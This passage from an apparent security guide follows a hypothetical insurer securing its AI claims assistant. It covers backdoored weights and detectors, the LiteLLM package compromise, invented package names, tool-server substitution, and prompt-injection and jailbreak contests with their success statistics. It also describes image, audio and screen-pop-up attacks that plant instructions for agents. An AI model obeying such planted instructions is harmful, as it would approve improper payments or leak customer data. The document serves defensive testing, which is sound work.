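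A restricted loader runs only the functions on a short approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has had one switched on by default since late 2024. It also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4 percent had at least one model that the restricted loader couldn't open. Some libraries turn the restriction off so their users' models will load.

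The simplest policy for the insurer is to refuse pickle files. Many repositories also offer the same model in safetensors. If a model the insurer needs exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data, keep the converted file and wipe the machine. Isolation matters because, as CoSAI points out, systems that convert files run the same risk as any others that open them.

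### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A model in a safe format with a valid signature can still have a backdoor. Some detection methods run the model and search for suspicious outputs or for the backdoor's trigger. Others examine the weights directly, often by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combined several of these methods in one scanner and tried it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A buyer could therefore reject four models, but couldn't tell which of the other 18 had a backdoor. For this reason, Tanveer recommends the scanner for investigating models, not for approving them. The results also come from the models used to develop the scanner, which tends to make a scanner look more accurate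 than it is.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to look for backdoor triggers without test questions or a collection of known backdoors. The method ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase, and an investigator can then try that token on the model. But the two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are very small by current standards. In eight further models, trained with a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in some individual parts of the model.

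Other methods need materials that a buyer rarely has. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a classifier that worked well across standard tests but had to be trained on models already labelled clean or poisoned. TRACE could detect backdoors only when it had examples of backdoored fine-tuning to compare with. Even then, it scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

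Comparing a model with its original also can't reveal a backdoor that the original already had. The insurer therefore has good reason to reject a model that a detector flags, but it shouldn't put much trust in a model just because it passes. It should still run whatever detector it can afford, especially on models and adapters that strangers have modified. The $500 limit on automatic payments protects it from backdoors that detectors miss.

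### Software packages

A model's weights need software to run them, and that software usually comes from public registries. LiteLLM, for example, is a Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. It gets more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they collected passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy. The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release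 process.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. An NHS security alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the upload. A company checking its own records should use the wider period in LiteLLM's advice to users, from 10:39 to 16:00. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* says its team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00.

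According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, a bug exposed the attack on LiteLLM by making the malware start copies of itself endlessly until a machine crashed. Without that bug, the malware might have collected credentials for much longer. LiteLLM's first account doesn't identify who noticed the attack.

Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because only the published packages were malicious. Pinning, which means recording the exact version of each package and installing only those versions, would have helped. LiteLLM's official ready-made image pinned its packages, so people who used it were safe. Anyone who installed the latest version of LiteLLM that morning could have received a malicious one. People who had not asked for LiteLLM could also have received it if another package they used depended on it.

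The insurer should pin every package, including those that other packages bring in, and record their hashes. It can also wait a week before adopting a new release, which would have been more than enough in LiteLLM's case. The wait leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so somebody needs the authority to skip it for an urgent security fix.

Since the attack, LiteLLM has rebuilt its release process and started signing its ready-made images. It also compared releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the public source code and found that they matched. This comparison is worth making for any package that handles credentials.

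### Package names that a model made up

Attackers can publish a package whose name is a likely misspelling of a popular one and wait for someone to mistype it, without breaking into a real project. Models that write code have created a new version of this problem, because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can publish their own packages under those names.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages the samples called for. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. At the commercial rate, a programmer who accepted 40 recommendations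 would get about two invented packages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may well be lower.

An invented package name is normally harmless, because the installation fails and the programmer finds another package. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the programmer gets the attacker's package. Attackers can often predict which names to register, because many of them recur. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43 percent of those names came back in all ten attempts.

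Checking that a package exists is therefore no protection, because the attacker has created it. The insurer can keep a list of approved packages and let its programmers and coding agents install only from that list. When someone wants to add a package, another employee checks how old it is, who maintains it and whether established projects use it. The check takes perhaps 15 minutes per package and will annoy people. The restriction matters most for coding agents, which may install a package before anyone has seen its name.

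### Outside tools

The claims assistant looks up repair prices through a tool server, a program that offers tools to models using the Model Context Protocol. The model chooses when to use a tool based on the server's description of it. A compromised server can therefore mislead the assistant through a tool's description as well as its results.

Chang and colleagues divide the threats to this protocol into four groups. Some mislead the model into making harmful calls, and some replace or imitate a trusted tool. The others give an attacker access to files, internal services or secrets, or run hidden code. In one example, an attacker registers a tool with the same name as a legitimate database tool but a higher priority, so agents send their queries to the attacker.

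The insurer can defend against that substitution by listing the exact servers the assistant may use. It can also save the approved tool names and descriptions, compare them with the current ones each time the assistant connects, and suspend any tool whose description has changed until somebody has read the new one.

These checks work less well for a server that another company runs. The insurer can't pin the code on someone else's machines, so the repair-price company could change how the tool works without changing its description. The insurer should check the results instead. If the usual price for a window is $300 and the tool returns $3,000, a person should look at the claim. The assistant should send the tool only the details it needs, such as the type of window and the postcode, so that a compromised server exposes little about the customer.

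### A trial run before production

The last check before production is to run the assembled system on an isolated machine with fake customer data and credentials. A program records which files the system opens and which network addresses it tries to reach. Software that only computes answers from a model's weights has no reason to contact an unfamiliar server, so any attempt is a clear warning.

CoSAI suggests recording the system's normal calls to other software during training, fine-tuning and validation, then comparing its behaviour in operation with that record. This also helps detect malicious code that is inactive during the trial and starts working later. Whenever the insurer changes the system, the comparison will raise false alarms until someone updates the record.

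### An AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. CoSAI recommends keeping one along with model cards, which describe what a model is for and how its developer made it. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, also have fields for models and datasets. Build tools can fill in much of the software part, but a person usually has to add where the data came from.

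Here is a short version for the insurer's assistant, with invented names and shortened hashes.

| Component | Version | Supplier | Hash | Provenance and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Heron-8B | 2.1, safetensors | Heron Labs | 7c1e…90af | Signature valid; training data not disclosed |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 2.1 | Heron Labs | b482…13d7 | In the signed manifest; template read by an engineer |
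| Fine-tuning data | Claims to February 2026 | Insurer | 05fa…c66e | Signed by data science lead; linked to source list |
| Fine-tuned model | Claims-4 | Insurer | e93b…2a08 | Built from the three components above; signed after training |
| Model-running software | 3.4.2 | Open-source project | 41d0…7bb5 | Pinned; 63 further packages listed separately |
| Repair-price tool | Description saved 3 March | Outside company | 9a27…f41c | Hash covers the description only; server code not available |

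Like the source list for datasets, a bill of materials is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. When news of the LiteLLM attack came out, a company with a complete bill of materials could search it for the two version numbers and know within minutes whether it was affected. Without one, a company had to search its computers and its build records, and might have missed a copy installed with another package. CoSAI recommends documenting the tools and libraries behind each training run for the same reason.

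The entries "not disclosed" and "not available" belong in the list, because they tell the insurer where it is relying on trust.

The insurer should generate a new list with every release and occasionally compare it with what is installed, because an engineer fixing a fault at night may install a package by hand and forget to mention it.

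## Testing resistance to hostile text and queries

The insurer has to attack its own claims assistant before release to learn how it will respond to a policyholder who wants money for an undamaged window, because the bill of materials lists only the assistant's components. Testing should start with wording that makes the assistant approve claims, which the insurer ranked as its most expensive threat.

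### Setting up the test

A test plan should specify five things before testing starts: which asset is at stake, what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts the attacker gets, what counts as success, and who judges it. A team that defines success later can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. The plan below covers three of the insurer's threats.

| | Customer's wording | Instruction in a policy document | Leak of another claim |
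|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Money, up to $500 a payment | Money, up to $500 a payment | Other customers' files |
| Attacker's access | Sends messages and reads replies | Edits one document, can't see replies | Sends messages and reads replies |
| Attempts | 50 per tester for each claim | 10 versions of each document | 50 per tester |
| Success | The payment service receives an approval for damage the policy excludes | An honest customer's claim leads to a payment the policy doesn't allow | A reply contains a detail from an invented customer's file |
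| Grader | Program that reads the payment log | The same program | Text search, then a person |

Testers should usually get more access than a typical attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attackers, who can only send queries, into those who see a model's numerical scores for each possible output and those who see only its final answer. The insurer's customers see only the answer, but the assistant is based on an open-weight model, so a fraudster can download the original and practise attacks on it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The insurer should therefore let its testers practise on the base model too, and tell them how the defences work.

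An AI system's actions are easier to grade than its words. A program can check the payment log, but a reply that partly reveals a customer's address needs interpretation. Many testers use a second language model for this, which is quick but unreliable because the attack text can fool that model too. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The plan also needs several hundred ordinary claims, run through the same version of the assistant, because an assistant that refuses everybody would pass all three tests in the table.

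### What counts as a hostile input

The standard definition of an adversarial example comes from research on image classifiers. The attacker starts with an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*, and looks for the change *δ* that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer to the changed input. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets more wrong, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the original answer. For a photograph, ε might let each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 256.

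This definition doesn't transfer well to text. Adding the word "not" to a policy document is a tiny change, but it reverses the meaning, so a person's answer would change too. An attacker also has no reason to keep the change small if only the assistant reads the document. And an agent's task rarely has one correct answer to compare with, since the agent could handle a claim acceptably in many ways.

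For text and agents, it makes more sense to define what the attacker can write and what must not happen:

maximise P(forbidden event | the system reads z), over all texts z in A

A is the set of texts the attacker could get the system to read, such as any text that fits in one policy document. P is a probability because the same model can respond differently to the same text. The forbidden event is the success criterion from the test plan.

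Both definitions refer to a maximum, the worst input an attacker could find. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures the average over that list, which can be very far from the maximum.

### Old attacks and new ones

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted by an attacker. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. In each scenario, the agent carries out a legitimate task and comes across data that contains the attacker's instructions. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor.

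The strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks using some of the workplace tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on the set-aside tasks, which shows that it worked beyond the tasks used to design it. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know a company's system in detail.

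If CAISI had only rerun the known attacks, it would have reported an improvement. Researchers have tested many defences this way. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

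They used automated searches and a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The insurer therefore shouldn't rely on an automated tool alone. It can't organise a contest of that size, but it can hire a few experienced testers for a week.

A test labelled "adaptive" may still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences against adversarial examples. Most of the defences had come with adaptive tests by their own inventors, but the paper found those tests incomplete. A buyer should ask who attacked the product, for how long, and whether they knew how it worked.

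### What the large contests measured

In a month-long public contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models across 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks that arrived in outside data succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent. The gap was wider for attacks meant to trigger forbidden actions, at 36.8 percent compared with 4.2 percent.

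The results give an overall rate of 12.7 percent, but dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million gives 3.4 percent. The organisers divided by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. An attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, therefore means little without a definition of an attempt.

The organisers also selected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with 10 to 100 attacks per scenario.

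In a later contest, attackers had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

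People found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, even though its attack success rate was only half a percent. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. However, the attackers could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom have that much information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

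They replayed 2,679 successful attacks on other models. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Attacks taken from a weak model therefore make an easy test set, and a supplier who wants a good score has a reason to choose them.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between models' scores on hard science questions and their resistance to attack. Davies found almost no link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests using such competitions to compare models before adopting one. The insurer could do this when it next chooses a base model.

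### Repeated attempts and clean results

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2 percent and the attacker tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A policyholder can easily send 50 messages in an evening.

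Even if every attack fails in testing, the system may still be vulnerable. Suppose the insurer runs 300 independent tests and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is 0.99 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the insurer can say only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, an attacker with 50 attempts has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

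If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. The insurer would need 3,000 tests without a successful attack to bring that limit down to 0.1 percent.

Both calculations assume independence, which often fails. When CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had been an independent 57 percent chance, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. The rate probably fell short because some attacks worked nearly every time, while others hardly ever worked and gained little from repetition. The average also did not reflect differences in harm, since one task only sent a harmless email and another ran a malicious program.

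Attack attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt is usually better than their first, and they share what works.

Repeating the same tests can make a clean result look stronger than it is. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent that replaces permission requests with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If the 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4 percent. If the ten runs of a scenario always come out the same way, there are only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4 percent.

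The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack designed for this system, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. This result does not contradict the earlier statistics, because a confidence limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. The insurer should therefore pay to test more kinds of attack before it pays for more repetitions.

### The results from 2026

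Developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the rates vary widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's added safeguards.

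Later models did far better. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks on web-browsing agents without safeguards succeeded in 80.41 percent of cases against Opus 4.6 and in one of 148 cases against Anthropic's Mythos Preview. With safeguards, none of the 148 attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded, though the true rate could still be about 2 percent. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded in 0.41 percent of cases against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8.

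Attacks through outside data remain harder to resist than direct ones. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. These figures can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5, because the two companies used different attacks and scenarios.

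The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is often more informative than a percentage. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system they tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies gives the increase as from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and attributes such gains to engineering effort. Protection also varies with the type of request. Davies reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours to find for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

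In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That finding is useful context for a more encouraging result from July, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, working for the research group FAR.AI, tested four companies' models with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one subject area.

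Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak. Of 500 jailbreaks that experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, Timm and colleagues report only a lower bound on the cost of finding one.

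The leaderboard excludes, by design, attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including UK AISI's technique. It is therefore useful for identifying poorly protected models, but a model with no failures on it has been shown to withstand only the fixed attacks in the test.

### Extraction and privacy tests

To test for model extraction, a tester opens an ordinary customer account, collects the assistant's answers and trains a copy on them. The tester then gives both models new claims and measures how often they agree. Doing this with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 answers shows roughly how many queries a useful copy needs, which helps the insurer decide how many to allow per account. Some model developers also try to detect extraction directly. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests related to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

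Privacy tests need preparation before training. The data science lead can add a few invented claims to the fine-tuning data, each with a made-up name and telephone number. If a tester later gets the model to produce one of those numbers, the model must have memorised it, because the number exists nowhere else. The insurer should remove the invented claims from its payment records so that nobody settles them.

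To test for membership inference, the tester needs 1,000 claims from the training data and 1,000 similar ones that the insurer kept out of it. The attack must then separate the two sets. Average accuracy is a poor measure here, since an attack that identifies 30 people's claims with near certainty and guesses on the rest would score barely above half. A better measure is the number of training claims the attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging no more than, say, ten of the others. Defences against membership inference also need adaptive tests, since Nasr and colleagues list them among the defences that later researchers broke.

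An assistant can also leak records that were not in its training data if it looks them up for someone who is not authorized to see them. In the 2025 contest, attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8 percent of the time when the attacker messaged the agent directly and 29.8 percent of the time when the attack came through outside data.

### Comparing the defences

Nasr and colleagues tested four groups of defences. They warn against using the results to rank individual defences, because they tested each one on the benchmark its inventors had used.

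| Defence | Results against fixed attacks | Attack success after adaptation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating the trusted text | Attack success as low as 1% | Above 95% | Longer inputs |
| Training on known attacks | Attack success of 2% for one defence | 96% for the same defence, 100% for another | A training run |
| Separate classifiers that filter text | Block some unsophisticated attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for a fourth | More false alarms than the other groups |
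| Hidden checks that the attacker doesn't know about | Almost no missed attacks for one defence | 95% for another, when the attacker knew how it worked | An extra model run for each check |

Training a model on a fixed list of attacks teaches it to resist those attacks, but not necessarily others. Drawing on experience with image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues recommend a form of adversarial training that takes more computation because it keeps searching for new attacks on the current version of the model. This protects the model only against the kinds of attack the search covers. Training can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refuses more harmless requests related to cybersecurity.

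Classifiers are easier to add because the main model stays as it is, but they make the system less useful to some honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers guarding Fable 5 against misuse trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests, which then go to a weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that such safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a coding benchmark by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It adds that all the successful attacks in Anthropic's tests of that system ran on the weaker model that takes over. A company that hands suspicious requests to a second model therefore has to test that model just as thoroughly.

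Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The company still accepts some blocking of harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin, and it has found no jailbreak of critical severity.

The insurer can estimate the same trade-off. Suppose a classifier stops 90 percent of simple attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest conversations. With 50,000 conversations a year, of which 100 are simple attacks, it would flag 90 attacks and about 500 honest customers. Stopping those attacks would not justify refusing that many honest customers. Sending the flagged conversations to a human claims handler instead would take about 98 hours of work a year, at ten minutes each, and the honest customers would still get an answer.

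The simplest way to separate trusted from untrusted text is to mark which is which and ask the model to treat them differently, but the table shows that this worked badly against adapted attacks. A stronger approach limits what the untrusted text can influence, however the model interprets it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because the same attacks worked on many models and in many scenarios.

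For example, the insurer could have one model read the policy document without access to tools and fill in a two-field form stating whether the policy covers the damage and up to what amount. The part of the system that approves payments would receive only the form. An instruction hidden in the document then couldn't reach the payment service, although a false statement about cover could still get through. A two-field form also can't express an unusual exception, so a person would have to handle those claims.

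None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked this way, so their results aren't evidence for or against it. The insurer would have to attack its own version to find out whether it works. If its testers still get improper payments approved, the insurer should lower the $500 limit before release.

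## Testing images, audio, video and sensor input

The insurer's tests have used only typed messages and documents, but its claimants also send photographs and voice messages. A photograph of a broken window may show a note on the sill, and the assistant reads the note as well as looking at the damage.

### How pictures and sound reach the model

A language model works on lists of numbers. The system splits a typed message into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. For a photograph, a separate network called an image encoder typically divides the image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each square. Another layer then converts those lists into the same form as the ones for text. Sound goes through a similar process, with short slices of a recording in place of squares. The main model receives the lists from text, images and sound as one long sequence.

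A filter that checks only typed text misses most image, audio, video and sensor input. If a customer types "photo attached" and the photograph contains an instruction, the filter checks only those two harmless words and approves the message. Voice can be just as hard to check. Some systems transcribe speech first, so a text filter can check the transcript, but a model that takes in sound directly may never produce one.

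### Five classes of attack

The simplest attack puts plain instructions in an image, a recording or a video. Anyone who looked or listened carefully would notice them, but often nobody checks the input.

Other attacks make changes people do not notice, such as tiny adjustments to thousands of pixels. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) traces the idea of using such changes as hidden instructions to a 2023 paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who tried it with both images and sounds.

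Preprocessing can also introduce hostile content. Many systems shrink large photographs before passing them to the model, and in 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that this can reveal instructions that weren't visible at full size. A claims handler who opens the original file would see nothing wrong.

Some content is harmful only when modalities are combined. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to read out the claim of "the person named in the picture" and attach a photo of a neighbour's letterbox with the name on it. Separate text and image filters could miss this because the text contains no name and a photo of a letterbox is harmless on its own. Shayegani and colleagues described an early attack of this type in *Jailbreak in Pieces*.

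Finally, an attacker can send false signals to a physical sensor. If the insurer gave its customers water-leak detectors, somebody could press a wet sponge against one. The detector would work correctly and send a genuine file reporting water, even though there was no leak.

Cisco's taxonomy, by Chang and colleagues, lists most of these attacks, but the appendix gives only their names, so testers have to write the test cases themselves. In 2026 OWASP widened its prompt injection entry to include cross-modal attacks, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as instructions hidden in images, audio or video. The last column of the table applies that description to each class.

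| Class of attack | Nearest entries in Cisco's taxonomy | Within OWASP's prompt injection entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable instructions | AISubtech-1.4.1, image-text injection; 1.4.3, audio command injection; 1.4.4, video overlay manipulation | Yes |
| Changes people do not notice | AISubtech-1.4.2, image manipulation | Only if they carry an instruction |
| Changes from preprocessing | None of its own; AISubtech-1.4.1 is closest | Only if they reveal an instruction |
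| Harmless apart, harmful together | AITech-19.2, fusion payload split; AITech-19.1, cross-modal inconsistency exploits, for inputs that contradict each other | Yes, if the parts form an instruction |
| False signals to sensors | AITech-17.1, sensor spoofing | No |

### The same instruction as text and as a picture

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave models the same injected instructions as text and as pictures of text, and found that using pictures made prompt injection harder.

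The first tests used harmless instructions. In 21 pairs, the two instructions contradicted each other, for example by asking for a reply in French and in German. Six models followed almost every instruction given alone, whether as text or as an image. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one.

The researchers then tested ten models with hostile instructions. In the hardest test, on simulated banking tasks, they pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven experts who spent 144 hours on the work. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

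| Model | Instruction as text | Same instruction as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The difference ranges from very large to almost nothing, so the insurer can't assume that its own model resembles Claude Haiku 4.5. The study also used images of plain black text on white and excluded attacks that exploit the design of a picture. An attacker who controls the whole picture might do better.

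Zhang, Baroian and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because models learn to follow instructions mostly from typed examples. In one small model, this training raised the success rate of typed injections from 14.3 to 90.5 percent, while the rate for images stayed at zero. When the researchers trained three other models on harmless instructions presented as images, image attacks succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Models that learn to operate computers from screenshots may therefore lose some of this protection.

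Jailbreaks show the reverse pattern. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) used 1,900 harmful prompts to test four models with images and three with audio. The models tested with images refused nearly all the typed prompts. Moving part or all of a request into an image produced success rates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions as high as 89 percent for Meta's Llama 4 models, compared with peaks of between 17 and 24 percent for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V.

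The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and a language model graded the answers. All seven models are now old. The gap between the rates for typed requests and requests presented as images is probably more informative than the exact rates.

The two studies are compatible because following an instruction and refusing a harmful request are different behaviours, and training seems to have made both weaker for images. The assistant may be less likely to follow an instruction to approve a claim when it appears in a photograph rather than a message, but more likely to comply with a request it should refuse, so the insurer has to test both.

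### Voice messages

Just reading a request aloud can weaken a model's refusals. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, requests in plain synthetic speech got past the refusals of GPT-4o's audio version 25 percent of the time on the same technical subjects. Simple changes to the sound raised the rate to 74 percent. For general harmful content, most changes succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, so a model that passes a test on general harmful requests may still fail on technical ones.

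*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attack on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests. Plain speech succeeded 7.1 percent of the time. Placing the request inside a story raised this to 37.6 percent. The most successful attack kept the request the same and varied the voice, including its accent, emotion, age and speed. With 20 versions of each request, at least one version succeeded 45.8 percent of the time.

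More attempts explain only part of that increase. Another attack, which altered the recording with effects such as noise and echo, also had 20 attempts but reached only 22.3 percent. The speaker's manner therefore seems to matter too. This is a problem for an insurer because its honest customers have different accents and are often upset when they call about a burglary. Its ordinary test messages should include such voices so that the team can check whether the assistant treats them equally.

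The attack with varied voices took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for the story. Both are quick enough for a fraudster to use. The study didn't test typed versions of the attacks for comparison. It also sent synthetic speech directly to the models, so it doesn't show how well the attacks would work over the telephone.

### Agents that read screens

The claims assistant doesn't browse the web, but the insurer might later want an agent that compares repairers' prices online. Such agents often work from screenshots, and an attacker who controls an advertisement or pop-up on the page can use it to show them instructions.

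For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages that imitate ten real websites. Each page has a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again. Its button leads to a hostile destination that doesn't appear in the screenshot. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action, for example by typing a password or downloading a file.

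With no defence in place, the attacks succeeded 92.0 percent of the time against an agent that saw only screenshots and 89.3 percent against one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so a leading commercial model could resist the attacks much better. The study had no text-only version, so it doesn't show whether the pictures made the attacks more effective.

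The researchers next let an automated attacker revise each page up to ten times in response to the defence. Averaged over all the defences, these adapted attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time against both agents. Several of these defences had stopped almost every attack in an older test, where the pop-ups openly stated their harmful purpose.

The attacks also worked on models that the attacker had never queried. The researchers selected pages that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two other open models, where the pages succeeded 84 to 95 percent of the time.

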